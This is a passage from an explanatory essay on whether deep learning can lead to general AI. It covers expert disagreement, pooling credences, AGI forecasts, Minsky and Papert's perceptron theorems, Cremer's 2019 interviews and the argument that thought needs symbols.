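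Credentials don't settle this dispute. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, but Hinton left Google in 2023 over fears about the future of AI, while LeCun expects LLMs to stall. It is also unclear which credentials are relevant. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that knowing today's systems in detail tells you little for certain about a machine that doesn't exist yet, and that the disagreement is largely about how technologies develop over long periods. If this is right, AAAI's respondents have less authority on this question than on most others about AI. That weakens the case for deferring to the majority, so the critic has less support than she thought.

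Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Fortune (2025) points out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on hardware and energy. Among the sceptics, Rossi works for IBM, which backs hybrid AI. In an article on IBM's website (Brodsky, *Beyond big models*), she recommends combining neural networks with structured reasoning. Academics can't afford to train the largest models, so they have reason to hope that something cheaper will matter more. An interest is a good reason to check someone's argument carefully and give their bare opinion less weight, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

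The number of experts who hold a view counts for less as evidence when they copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. The believers in deep learning may all have got their optimism from the same few companies and graphs, but the majority also read the same papers and went to the same conferences. If everyone in each camp had copied a single opinion, the novice would face one opinion against one, which is better for the minority than 24 against 76.

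Track records would be the best guide, but too few AGI forecasts have come due for anyone to measure the forecasters' accuracy, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked. They also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some old predictions of accelerating technology have failed. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production in the 1900s and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

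Some dissenting minorities deserve to be ignored. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. If he had been right, drugs that attack HIV would not have helped patients, but combinations of them cut AIDS deaths in the United States by nearly half in 1997. The view that deep learning can lead to AGI has not failed a comparable test. Some predictions about when AGI would arrive have failed, but someone who expected it in 2050 hasn't yet been wrong about anything important.

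### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers separately debate what people should do when someone just as capable, with the same evidence, disagrees with them. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends splitting a restaurant bill equally each work out the share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that because they have been equally reliable in the past, each should become much less confident. Adam Elga defended a similar position that year, arguing that you should give an equal's opinion the same weight as your own. Such views are called conciliatory.

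Christensen adds that you must judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. The friend who got $43 can't say that the other must be bad at arithmetic because the answer is $43. Likewise, the critic can't dismiss the believers as poor judges just because they believe in deep learning. She could if their answer were absurd on its face, as when a friend announces a share larger than the whole bill. But the claim that a method that has kept improving will go on improving until it reaches human level isn't absurd on its face, even if it is false.

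Elga argues that in messy disputes, such as the one over abortion, the two sides disagree about so many related questions that neither has to regard the other as an equal. The critic may think that the believers are also wrong about whether LLMs understand language, whether benchmarks measure anything and how the brain works. If so, she might not have to give their view equal weight, but this doesn't show that it deserves almost none. The believers could use the same argument to ignore her.

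Thomas Kelly defended the opposite, steadfast view in 2005. He argued that if you have judged the evidence correctly, you need not change your mind because an equal has misjudged it. He later gave other people's opinions more weight, as one part of the total evidence. The steadfast view supports a confident critic only if her evidence really does support her conclusion, and she can be nearly certain only if that evidence makes her conclusion nearly certain. Her confidence therefore still depends on her argument. If she has read the experts and can't find their mistake, the steadfast view doesn't help her identify it.

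### When agreement settles a question

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher of science Peter Vickers proposed a standard for when an outsider can treat a question as settled. He thinks a claim is safe from being overturned when at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact, without hedging, and their community is large, international and diverse. The claim that smoking causes cancer easily meets this standard.

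The threshold has to be high because large majorities have been wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, until the evidence of the 1960s changed their minds. A respectable minority defended it throughout, especially outside the United States, so anyone who required 95% agreement across a diverse community before ruling out a theory would not have ruled out drift.

AAAI's 76% and the 84% both fall well short of 95%. The respondents' claim falls even further short, because most of them said only that one version of deep learning was unlikely to lead to AGI, not that deep learning's failure is an established fact. Surely far fewer than 76% would say it is an established fact that no deep learning system can lead to AGI.

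The 95% on Metaculus doesn't meet Vickers's standard either, because it is a probability and his standard is about the share of scientists who would call a claim an established fact. If everyone in a community gave a claim a 95% chance, that share would be zero.

### Putting numbers on the minority

Combining several people's credences into one is called pooling. As an illustration, suppose that 76% of experts give a credence of 5% to the claim that deep learning can lead to AGI, and that the other 24% give it 70%. These credences are invented, since AAAI didn't ask for any. The simplest method is to average them, weighting each group by its size:

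0.76 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.70 ≈ 0.21

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Convert each credence to odds, raise the odds to the power of the group's share, multiply the results and convert back:

(0.05/0.95)^0.76 × (0.70/0.30)^0.24 ≈ 0.13, which is a probability of about 12%

The second method has the advantage of fitting Bayes' rule. If all the experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it counts, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. Its drawback is that a single expert with a credence of 0 makes the pooled credence 0, whatever the others think. The table shows the results of both methods under different assumptions.

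| Majority's credence | Minority's credence | Weight on the minority | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 24% | 21% | 12% |
| 5% | 70% | 50% (one voice against one) | 38% | 26% |
| 5% | 70% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 0% | 70% | 24% | 17% | 0% |
| 0% | 70% | 1/700 | 0.1% | 0% |

The first row is close to the fallback credence of 0.2 in the earlier examples, where a 5% chance of a flawed argument left the critic at about 1%. To get near certainty, she needed a fallback of about 0.1%. With the majority at 5%, no choice of weights can produce that, because both methods always give a result between the two groups' credences. Even if everyone in the majority were at exactly zero, an average of 0.1% would require giving the minority only 1/700 of the weight, so each majority expert would count for about 220 times as much as each minority expert. It is hard to imagine what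 the critic could know about the two groups, short of a disproof, that would justify this.

Her one good reply is that if experts have independent evidence, the pooled credence should be more extreme than any average. If ten doctors each run a different test and each conclude that a patient is probably healthy, together they should be very sure of it. Forecasters often allow for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. Squaring the odds in the first row brings 12% down to 1.7%, and reaching 0.1% takes a power of about 3.4. But AI researchers mostly see the same results and interpret them differently, which gives much less reason to push the number towards zero.

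### Expert forecasts since the survey

The AAAI survey dates from before most of the recent progress in AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a better source for current opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up in 2025 to question the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies.

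One of the early questions went wrong. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each description as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to see it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

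0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

which isn't her credence in anything. The critics also objected that even the slow description included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that panellists had nothing slower to choose. The institute answered that "best match" covers slower outcomes too. It accepted the point about probabilities and corrected its report, as well as the post Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

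*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the panel's latest AGI forecasts, collected in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050, which implies overall chances of roughly 20% and 40%.

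This time the institute asked for a probability, but it was still the probability that the panel would vote that AGI had arrived. An expert who expects AGI to arrive but the panel to keep arguing about it would give a lower number than her probability of AGI itself. The question also didn't mention deep learning. If the Metaculus users are right that the first AGI would almost certainly be based on deep learning, the two forecasts together imply about a three-in-four chance of AGI from deep learning this century. Multiplying the answers of two different groups is crude, but the true probability would have to be lower by a huge factor to support the critic.

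Forecasts like these depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the equivalent date in a survey from only a year before. Forecasts that vary this much can't support certainty in either direction.

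### A forecast that came due early

LEAP also asked about something easier to check. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude's help.

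Some of the low forecasts were more reasonable than they look, because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Several forecasters gave this as a reason to expect nothing official by 2027 or even 2030. But the rule can't explain the low forecasts for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 30% or less for that date, and a tenth gave 10% or less.

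Experts had underestimated AI in mathematics before. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, they gave AI systems an 8.6% chance of the gold-medal performance they achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The tournament had 172 questions, so a few big surprises were to be expected. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers.

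Still, this is the kind of track record that Goldman wanted novices to use. The most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least 81% for 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave at most 30%. By Bayes' rule, the proof should shift a novice's trust towards the optimists by a factor of at least 2.7. If the believers and sceptics in the pooling example had differed by a factor of 2.7, the minority's weight would rise from 24% to about 46%, and the average from 21% to about 35%. The people in that example are not LEAP's experts, and one result in mathematics shouldn't count for this much on a question about general intelligence, but the adjustment counts against the critic.

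The pessimists' reasons matter as well as their numbers. Some relied on history, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Their forecast was reasonable but wrong. Others argued that LLMs fundamentally could not do this kind of work, and that it would take "entirely new architectures". That claim about the limits of a method proved false within about fourteen months.

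## Earlier expert judgements on the limits of neural networks

Since the 1960s, experts have made judgements about what neural networks can't do, and we can now check some of them. The mathematical proofs have held up, but the unproved opinions have been much less accurate. Many forecasts by enthusiasts also failed.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple images. It had a grid of light sensors called a retina, a layer of detectors that each received signals from some of the sensors, and an output unit that computed a weighted sum of the detectors' outputs. If the sum exceeded a threshold, the output unit fired. Training changed only the weights in this sum.

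Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two prominent AI researchers at MIT, wanted to know what such machines could compute. The simplest limit concerns a single threshold unit with two inputs, which cannot compute "exclusive-or", a function that is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The unit would have to meet four conditions:

- With inputs 0 and 0 it stays off, so 0 ≤ *t*.
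- With inputs 1 and 0 it fires, so *a* > *t*.
- With inputs 0 and 1 it fires, so *b* > *t*.
- With inputs 1 and 1 it stays off, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

The two middle conditions give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. Therefore, no suitable weights exist for any training method to find.

Researchers already knew this by 1961, though people often describe it as the main result of *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969). Minsky and Papert went much further. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of sensors that any one of its detectors looks at, and asked what order a given task requires. Parity, which means telling whether the number of active sensors is odd or even, requires the highest possible order, because at least one detector has to look at every sensor on the retina.

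*Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) gives a short version of the proof. Any perceptron can be rewritten, without raising its order, so that each detector fires only when all of its sensors are active. Parity depends only on how many sensors are active, so we can average the weights until all detectors of the same size have the same weight. The total vote is then a polynomial in the number of active sensors, of degree at most the perceptron's order. As the number of active sensors goes from 0 to *n*, the answer flips at every step, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold *n* times, which requires a degree of at least *n*. Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron had 400 sensors and at most 40 connections per detector, so no amount of training could have taught it parity over the whole retina.

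Another theorem shows that a perceptron cannot always tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector covers only a small circle of the retina. Minsky and Papert took a long figure that was in two pieces. A change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. To classify the original figure and both singly changed figures correctly, each change alone must add enough votes to push the total over the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes adds both amounts, which pushes the total even further over the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

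These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert said very little about networks with more layers. Near the end of the book they offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem.

### How backpropagation got round the theorems

Exclusive-or becomes easy to compute with one extra unit, called a hidden unit, between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and a weight of 1 from each input, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 1 from each input, and a weight of −2 from the hidden unit. It receives 1 and fires when one input is active, but receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off when both are.

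Researchers in the 1960s knew this too, but they had no way to train the hidden units, because the training data specify what the output should be but not what a hidden unit should do. A threshold unit also jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that backpropagation could trace the error from the output back through the hidden layers. LeCun was studying a similar scheme at the same time.

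Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and the training got stuck only twice. They also taught networks parity with up to eight inputs. The hidden units in effect learned to count the active inputs. One came on if at least one input was active, the next if at least two were, and so on, and the output unit alternately added and subtracted their signals. They concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about many-layered machines "was misplaced".

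The theorems still held even though the guess had failed. Each of those counting units looks at every input, as the parity theorem requires of at least one unit. In a LessWrong comment posted under his name, Minsky argued more generally that backpropagation could not refute the book, because almost all of the book is about whether suitable weights exist, and backpropagation is only a way to search for them.

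In the same comment, Minsky also guessed that a network without loops could not tell one object from several unless it had about as many layers as the picture has points, though he admitted to having no "decent proof". He was wrong, because a network can first work out which pairs of points are one step apart, then combine those results to find paths of two steps, then four, then eight. On a picture of 100 by 100 points, 14 doublings cover every possible path, so about 30 layers are enough, not 10,000. Some of those layers would need around a trillion units, which is far too many to be practical, but that number grows as the cube of the number of points, not exponentially.

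Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, was unimpressed with the new networks for a different reason. One of the exclusive-or runs had taken 2,232 presentations to learn a task with four cases, and he wondered whether to be more impressed that the machine had learned at all or that it had learned so laboriously. This was a fair question in 1988, but it concerns efficiency, and someone can think deep learning is very inefficient without thinking it will fail.

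### How much harm the book did

*Perceptrons* is popularly said to have stopped research on neural networks for more than a decade. Papert retold this story as a fairy tale in which he and Minsky were the huntsmen sent to murder Snow White. He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the work, and that they had thought research on neural networks was wasting money and effort. But he said that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons can do, and that AI researchers misread it as a proof that all neural networks were useless because they were used to judging whole methods as good or bad.

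The dates suggest that the field was in trouble before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried repeatedly to train networks with several layers, failed, and moved on to adaptive antennas in the mid-1960s. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, stopped when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't get the large grants he wanted, and an official at the US Office of Naval Research, his main funder, later recalled that this was true "well before" the book. But the book made it harder for the field to recover. Funders and researchers widely took it as the definitive judgement on neural networks of every kind, and Rosenblatt died in 1971, so few people were left to dispute it.

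His colleague David Block had replied in a 1970 review. Block wrote that perceptron researchers saw the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", whereas Minsky and Papert treated it as the finished design. He added that people can't see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so failing at parity doesn't disqualify a machine meant to match human perception. Both objections still apply to many arguments about the limits of deep learning.

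Minsky and Papert had worked on perceptrons for years. Even so, Papert wrote, some of their conjectures about these very simple machines took years to prove, and others turned out to be seriously flawed. He came away impressed by "the extraordinary difficulty of being sure" about the powers and limits of a computing machine. If it was that hard to be sure about networks with one layer, a critic's intuitions about every possible deep network deserve very little confidence.

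### What 25 experts thought in 2019

More recently, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts between 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that first showed many people how much LLMs could gain from scaling. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists, mathematicians and an engineer. In interviews lasting 30 to 60 minutes, she asked what stood between deep learning and "high-level machine intelligence", which she defined as algorithms that together perform like average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. One of her questions was "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?"

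Cremer wanted a wide range of arguments, so her sample can't show how common each view was. Most of the interviewees worked in or near London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley, and she did all the interviewing and classifying herself. She listed 40 limitations that they named, some of which overlap.

She then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both cited in support of opposite conclusions, and found five:

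- **Abstraction:** whether networks form abstract concepts.
- **Generalisation:** whether their performance on new examples is a reason for optimism.
- **Causal models:** whether they can, and need to, build compact models that explain how the world works.
- **Planning:** whether long-term planning will emerge if the training environment is complex enough.
- **Intervention:** whether they can, and need to, learn by acting on a complex real environment.

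The optimists expected a lot from scale. One thought existing techniques "would certainly work" with as much computation as evolution had used. The pessimists thought essential insights were missing, and rarely believed that more data and computation alone would produce new skills. One called the belief that progress would continue "blind faith unsupported by facts".

Few interviewees were certain, though, and one optimist argued that nobody should be. This person said that some reasonable models of AI progress give a 50% chance of success within ten years, so anyone whose overall estimate is 0.1% must be over 99% sure that those models are wrong. The arithmetic is right. If a model that gives a 50% chance has a weight of *w*, it contributes 0.5*w* to the overall estimate, so an estimate of 0.1% allows it a weight of at most 0.2%. The sceptic must therefore be at least 99.8% sure that the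 model is wrong, despite usually agreeing that everybody should be very uncertain about the subject.

### Where six of the limits stand in late 2026

One limitation on Cremer's list was that networks could not build or parse sentences by the rules of grammar. This no longer holds, since LLMs write grammatical prose in dozens of languages and can parse a sentence on request.

Neural networks have also mostly overcome the problem of variable binding, at least in practice. Variable binding means keeping track of which value belongs to which placeholder, such as who did what to whom in a sentence. An LLM has to do this hundreds of times to write a long working program. Marcus, who published a well-known critique of deep learning in 2018, has long argued that doing it reliably requires explicit symbols.

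Adversarial attacks are still a problem. In the classic version, somebody alters a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and the network misidentifies the object in it. LLMs have a similar weakness: people keep finding prompts that get them to break their rules. Developers have made such attacks harder, but nobody knows how to train a network that is immune to them.

Deep learning's need for large amounts of data is another limit that still holds. The pessimists complained that it needed disproportionate amounts of extra data for each new feature. LeCun made the same complaint in October 2026, when he compared deep learning with a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours.

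The interviewees also said that networks lacked disentangled representations, in which separate parts of the network represent separate things, such as an object's colour and its shape. This is still largely true, as single units in an LLM typically respond to several unrelated things. But LLMs became far more capable anyway, which supports the optimists who had said that disentanglement might not be essential for intelligence.

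The list also includes conscious perception. Researchers have no agreed test for it, so nobody can say whether the limit still holds. It also isn't clear that a machine would need to be conscious to do everything people can.

Most of these six judgements described what networks couldn't do in 2019, and many were accurate, so they shouldn't be scored as predictions. The pessimists were wrong in their further belief that scale would not produce new skills. Fluent language came mainly from scaling up the transformer, which already existed when Cremer did her interviews. They were less wrong about reasoning, which they also named as a missing skill. Engineers needed new kinds of training as well as scale, though still within deep learning, to get models to the point where Claude could help Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

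### "The sceptics have been wrong before"

Enthusiasts often argue that today's sceptics are probably wrong about general intelligence because Minsky and Papert were wrong about many-layered networks, Cremer's pessimists were wrong about language, and some of LEAP's forecasters were wrong about mathematics.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, accept that deep learning researchers have repeatedly proved sceptics wrong, but think this has taught the researchers to dismiss every objection as the view of uninformed outsiders. They argue that the obstacles have changed since the 1980s, when neural networks lacked data and computing power that later became available. Today a system may do well on a laboratory benchmark and then fail in a hospital or on a road, where unexpected situations keep arising and a single mistake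 can be catastrophic. In their view, success at recognising images is little evidence that a method can handle a different kind of problem.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples was predicting the future, which they called "the one thing it's really bad at". In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. However, Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking mainly of predictions about individual people, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. Those may be hard because people's lives are unpredictable, in which case no method will do much better.

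People also tend to choose examples of sceptics who were wrong about something that now works, because these make good stories, while hardly anyone remembers the sceptics who were right about something that never worked. In 1958, for example, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence, and everyone who doubted that it would was right.

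More recent optimists have also been wrong. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and need radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. Another company, Waymo, now carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities, but only within areas that it has selected.

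The optimists' failures differ somewhat from the sceptics'. Hinton and Musk were wrong about dates, and a missed deadline is strong evidence that the forecaster is bad at predicting dates but only weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. Minsky and Papert guessed that a whole line of research would never lead anywhere, and one success was enough to refute that. The optimists' record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year for AGI, but it is less useful to a critic who wants to show that deep learning will never produce it.

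### How far a track record can move a credence

Neural networks have overcome earlier limits, but they may not overcome all the remaining ones. Suppose general intelligence required overcoming all 40 limits on Cremer's list, and each had an independent 95% chance of being overcome. The chance of overcoming them all would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. An optimist could therefore be right about nearly every limit and still be wrong about general intelligence. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the limits overlap and some don't matter. If the 40 are really five separate problems, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The result depends almost entirely on the number of independent problems, which can't be inferred from the track record.

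A bad record also makes the sceptics' opinion weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that the opinion is false. Suppose a critic would give deep learning a 0.5 chance of success before hearing any expert's view. She learns that the experts she trusts think it will fail, and she assumes they are ten times more likely to think so if it will fail than if it will succeed. Her credence in success drops to 1/11, or about 0.09. If she then reads the history and lowers the factor from ten to two, her credence rises to 1/3. If she decides that their opinion is uninformative, it returns to 0.5. It can go higher only if the experts are so unreliable that she should believe the opposite of what they say, and nothing in the record is that bad.

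Even a low error rate, however, limits how far expert judgement can lower her credence. Suppose that when a method can succeed, experts mistakenly declare it hopeless one time in twenty. Their verdict is then at most twenty times more likely if the method will fail than if it will succeed. If her credence that it will succeed starts at 0.5, the verdict can't lower it below 1/21, or about 0.05. To reach 0.001 on expert judgement alone, she would need experts who make this mistake no more than about once in a thousand times. Nobody has shown that experts on neural networks are nearly that reliable, and two of the best were wrong in 1969.

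The strength of a proof doesn't depend on the track record of the person who found it. The theorems Minsky and Papert published in 1969 are still true, but they don't cover the networks that people build today.

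## The argument that thought needs symbols

Expert opinion can't bring the critic close to certainty, so she needs an argument of her own. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with humanity's long-term future, offered a prize for arguments that would change its views about AI. It had put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. One entrant made one such argument in an essay claiming that both figures should be close to zero, though its title put the 2043 figure at exactly zero. After complaints, the essayist apologised for the title but stood by the argument that human intelligence works by manipulating structured symbols, while deep learning only imitates the results.

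### Why Fodor and Pylyshyn thought minds use symbols

The essay builds on Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 attack on neural networks as a theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book can learn one of those sentences without the other, but native speakers never have such gaps.

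Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. If a mind represents John's loving the girl by arranging separate symbols for John, loving and the girl, it already has the symbols it needs to represent the girl's loving John. A rule for inferring "P" from "P and Q" likewise depends only on the form of the thought, so it applies whatever P and Q are. In the networks they were criticising, one unit might stand for the whole thought "P and Q" and another for "P", with a connection between them. That design doesn't guarantee that a network able to infer "P" from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R", or that the inference won't depend on something irrelevant, such as the day the network learned the premises.

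The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example of an idealised computer that has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) that a designer would have to make a special effort to build such a machine, whereas a network has to do something special to avoid such gaps in what it can represent.

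Fodor and Pylyshyn had "no objection at all" to the idea that a network might implement a symbol system, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, and they did not claim that networks can't think. They were arguing with psychologists who thought networks made symbols unnecessary. Someone could therefore accept their whole case and still expect deep learning to produce general intelligence, as long as training can get a network to implement the symbols.

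### How the essay gets to zero

The table sets out the essay's argument and what supports each step.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Human thought uses structured symbols | Evidence, though disputed: human thought is systematic |
| Deep learning does without them | Some evidence: leading researchers describe it that way, and GPT-3 failed a logic question |
| A network can imitate a symbol system without containing one | Evidence that networks write correct Python; assertion that they have not learned its rules |
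| Imitation will fail at planning and creativity | Assertion |
| Adding symbols to deep learning won't help either | Assertion |
| The chance of AGI by 2043 is close to zero | Follows only if all the steps above are nearly certain |

The essay's best argument uses Python, a programming language whose published grammar specifies exactly which statements are legal. Even in 2022, language models rarely made syntax errors in Python, although nobody had programmed the grammar into them. Geoffrey Hinton had said that neural networks' success at translation was the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. The essayist replied that, by the same reasoning, their success with Python would show that Python has no symbolic grammar, which is absurd because people designed it with one. A network's success at a task therefore doesn't show whether people use symbols to do it.

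This is a sound reply to Hinton, but its conclusion is about human psychology. It removes one reason for thinking that minds work without symbols, but it doesn't show that a machine needs them. If the network did write correct Python with no rules inside it, the example suggests that a machine doesn't need symbols.

The essayist also considered the possibility that the network had learned the rules of Python and was applying them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince had called this "implementational" connectionism, as opposed to the "eliminative" kind, which dispenses with rules. The essayist dismissed this possibility because it would teach us nothing new about Python. That may be a good reason for a linguist to ignore it, but the possibility is crucial to a forecast about AGI, because a network that had learned to implement symbols would have what deep learning is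 supposed to lack.

The essay's conclusion depends on there being a task at which imitation fails. Its one worked example is ":=", a newer piece of Python syntax that assigns a value in the middle of an expression. A programmer can look this up in the grammar and see that it is legal, but a model trained on older code has no way to determine that. The comparison is unfair because only the programmer gets to read the new grammar. A programmer who had seen only the old code wouldn't know either, and people can now paste the documentation into a model's prompt.

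The essayist doesn't even give a worked example for planning and creativity. The essayist wrote that deep learning struggles with them because, unlike language and Python, they don't supply plenty of examples to copy. But people have written down vast numbers of plans, proofs and stories. The claim is also hard to reconcile with AI systems' gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

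The case against hybrids of deep learning and symbolic reasoning is weaker still. The essay says that "apparently" they won't lead to AGI, then says that they could be very powerful. It also says that nobody can predict whether AGI is 10 or 500 years away, which is inconsistent with believing that the chance of AGI within 21 years is close to zero.

### A question about green cheese

In the one experiment the essay reports, the essayist gave GPT-3 two premises, that the moon is made of green cheese and that cows chew cud, and asked whether the first follows from the pair. The correct answer is yes, because "P and Q" implies "P" even when P is false. GPT-3 said no, apparently because the moon isn't made of cheese.

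One wrong answer refutes the claim that GPT-3 always follows this rule, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the rule or had it and was distracted by the cheese. Finding that out would have taken many more questions, with different wordings and less silly premises. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of whether an argument is logically valid, and that LLMs have the same weakness. If such a mistake proved that a thinker has no symbols, it would also prove that many humans have none.

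The failure says even less about networks that nobody had built yet. Suppose a model of GPT-3's generation had an 80% chance of failing the question if deep learning can lead to general intelligence, and a 90% chance if it can't. A credence of 0.2 should then fall to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

Anyone who counts this failure against deep learning should also count it in deep learning's favour when later models get such questions right.

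### Brains are networks too

A commenter objected that the essay's argument would apply equally to people. Brains are made of neurons, which look no more like a symbol system than an artificial network does, yet people reason with symbols. The essayist answered that brains must manage it somehow, since people invented Python, and that artificial networks differ from brains in many ways, such as learning by backpropagation. The commenter then asked which of these differences stops an artificial network from manipulating symbols, and the essayist didn't name one.

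The essayist conceded that artificial networks can represent symbolic computations, and would be happy for someone to get a deep learning system to perform them, but thought the field was nowhere near achieving this. That claim is about the state of research in 2022, so it might justify doubts about the next few years, but not a probability of zero for the next two decades.

Brains show only that some network can handle symbols, not that training can produce one. Evolution might have built the ability into us in a way that backpropagation could never reproduce. Marcus holds roughly this view.

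In their 2022 essay *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun defended the opposite view, that people acquire symbols by learning to use words and numerals, and that a network could do so too. They admitted that the networks of the time were unreliable. When they asked the image generator DALL-E for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. They thought better training might fix such errors, while Marcus thought the errors showed that the system had no grasp of how the parts of a sentence fit together.

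In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that it was a "monumental concession" for LeCun even to consider symbol manipulation, "learned or otherwise". Perhaps it was, but it doesn't help rule out deep learning. If both sides agree that human-like AI has to manipulate symbols, their remaining disagreement is about whether networks can learn to do it, which experiments can test.

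### Lake and Baroni's experiment

The best-known test is in Lake and Baroni's *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They invented a seven-word language. Four words stood for coloured circles, and three were instructions for rearranging or repeating them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then had to work out the meaning of 10 new phrases. They got 80.7% exactly right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

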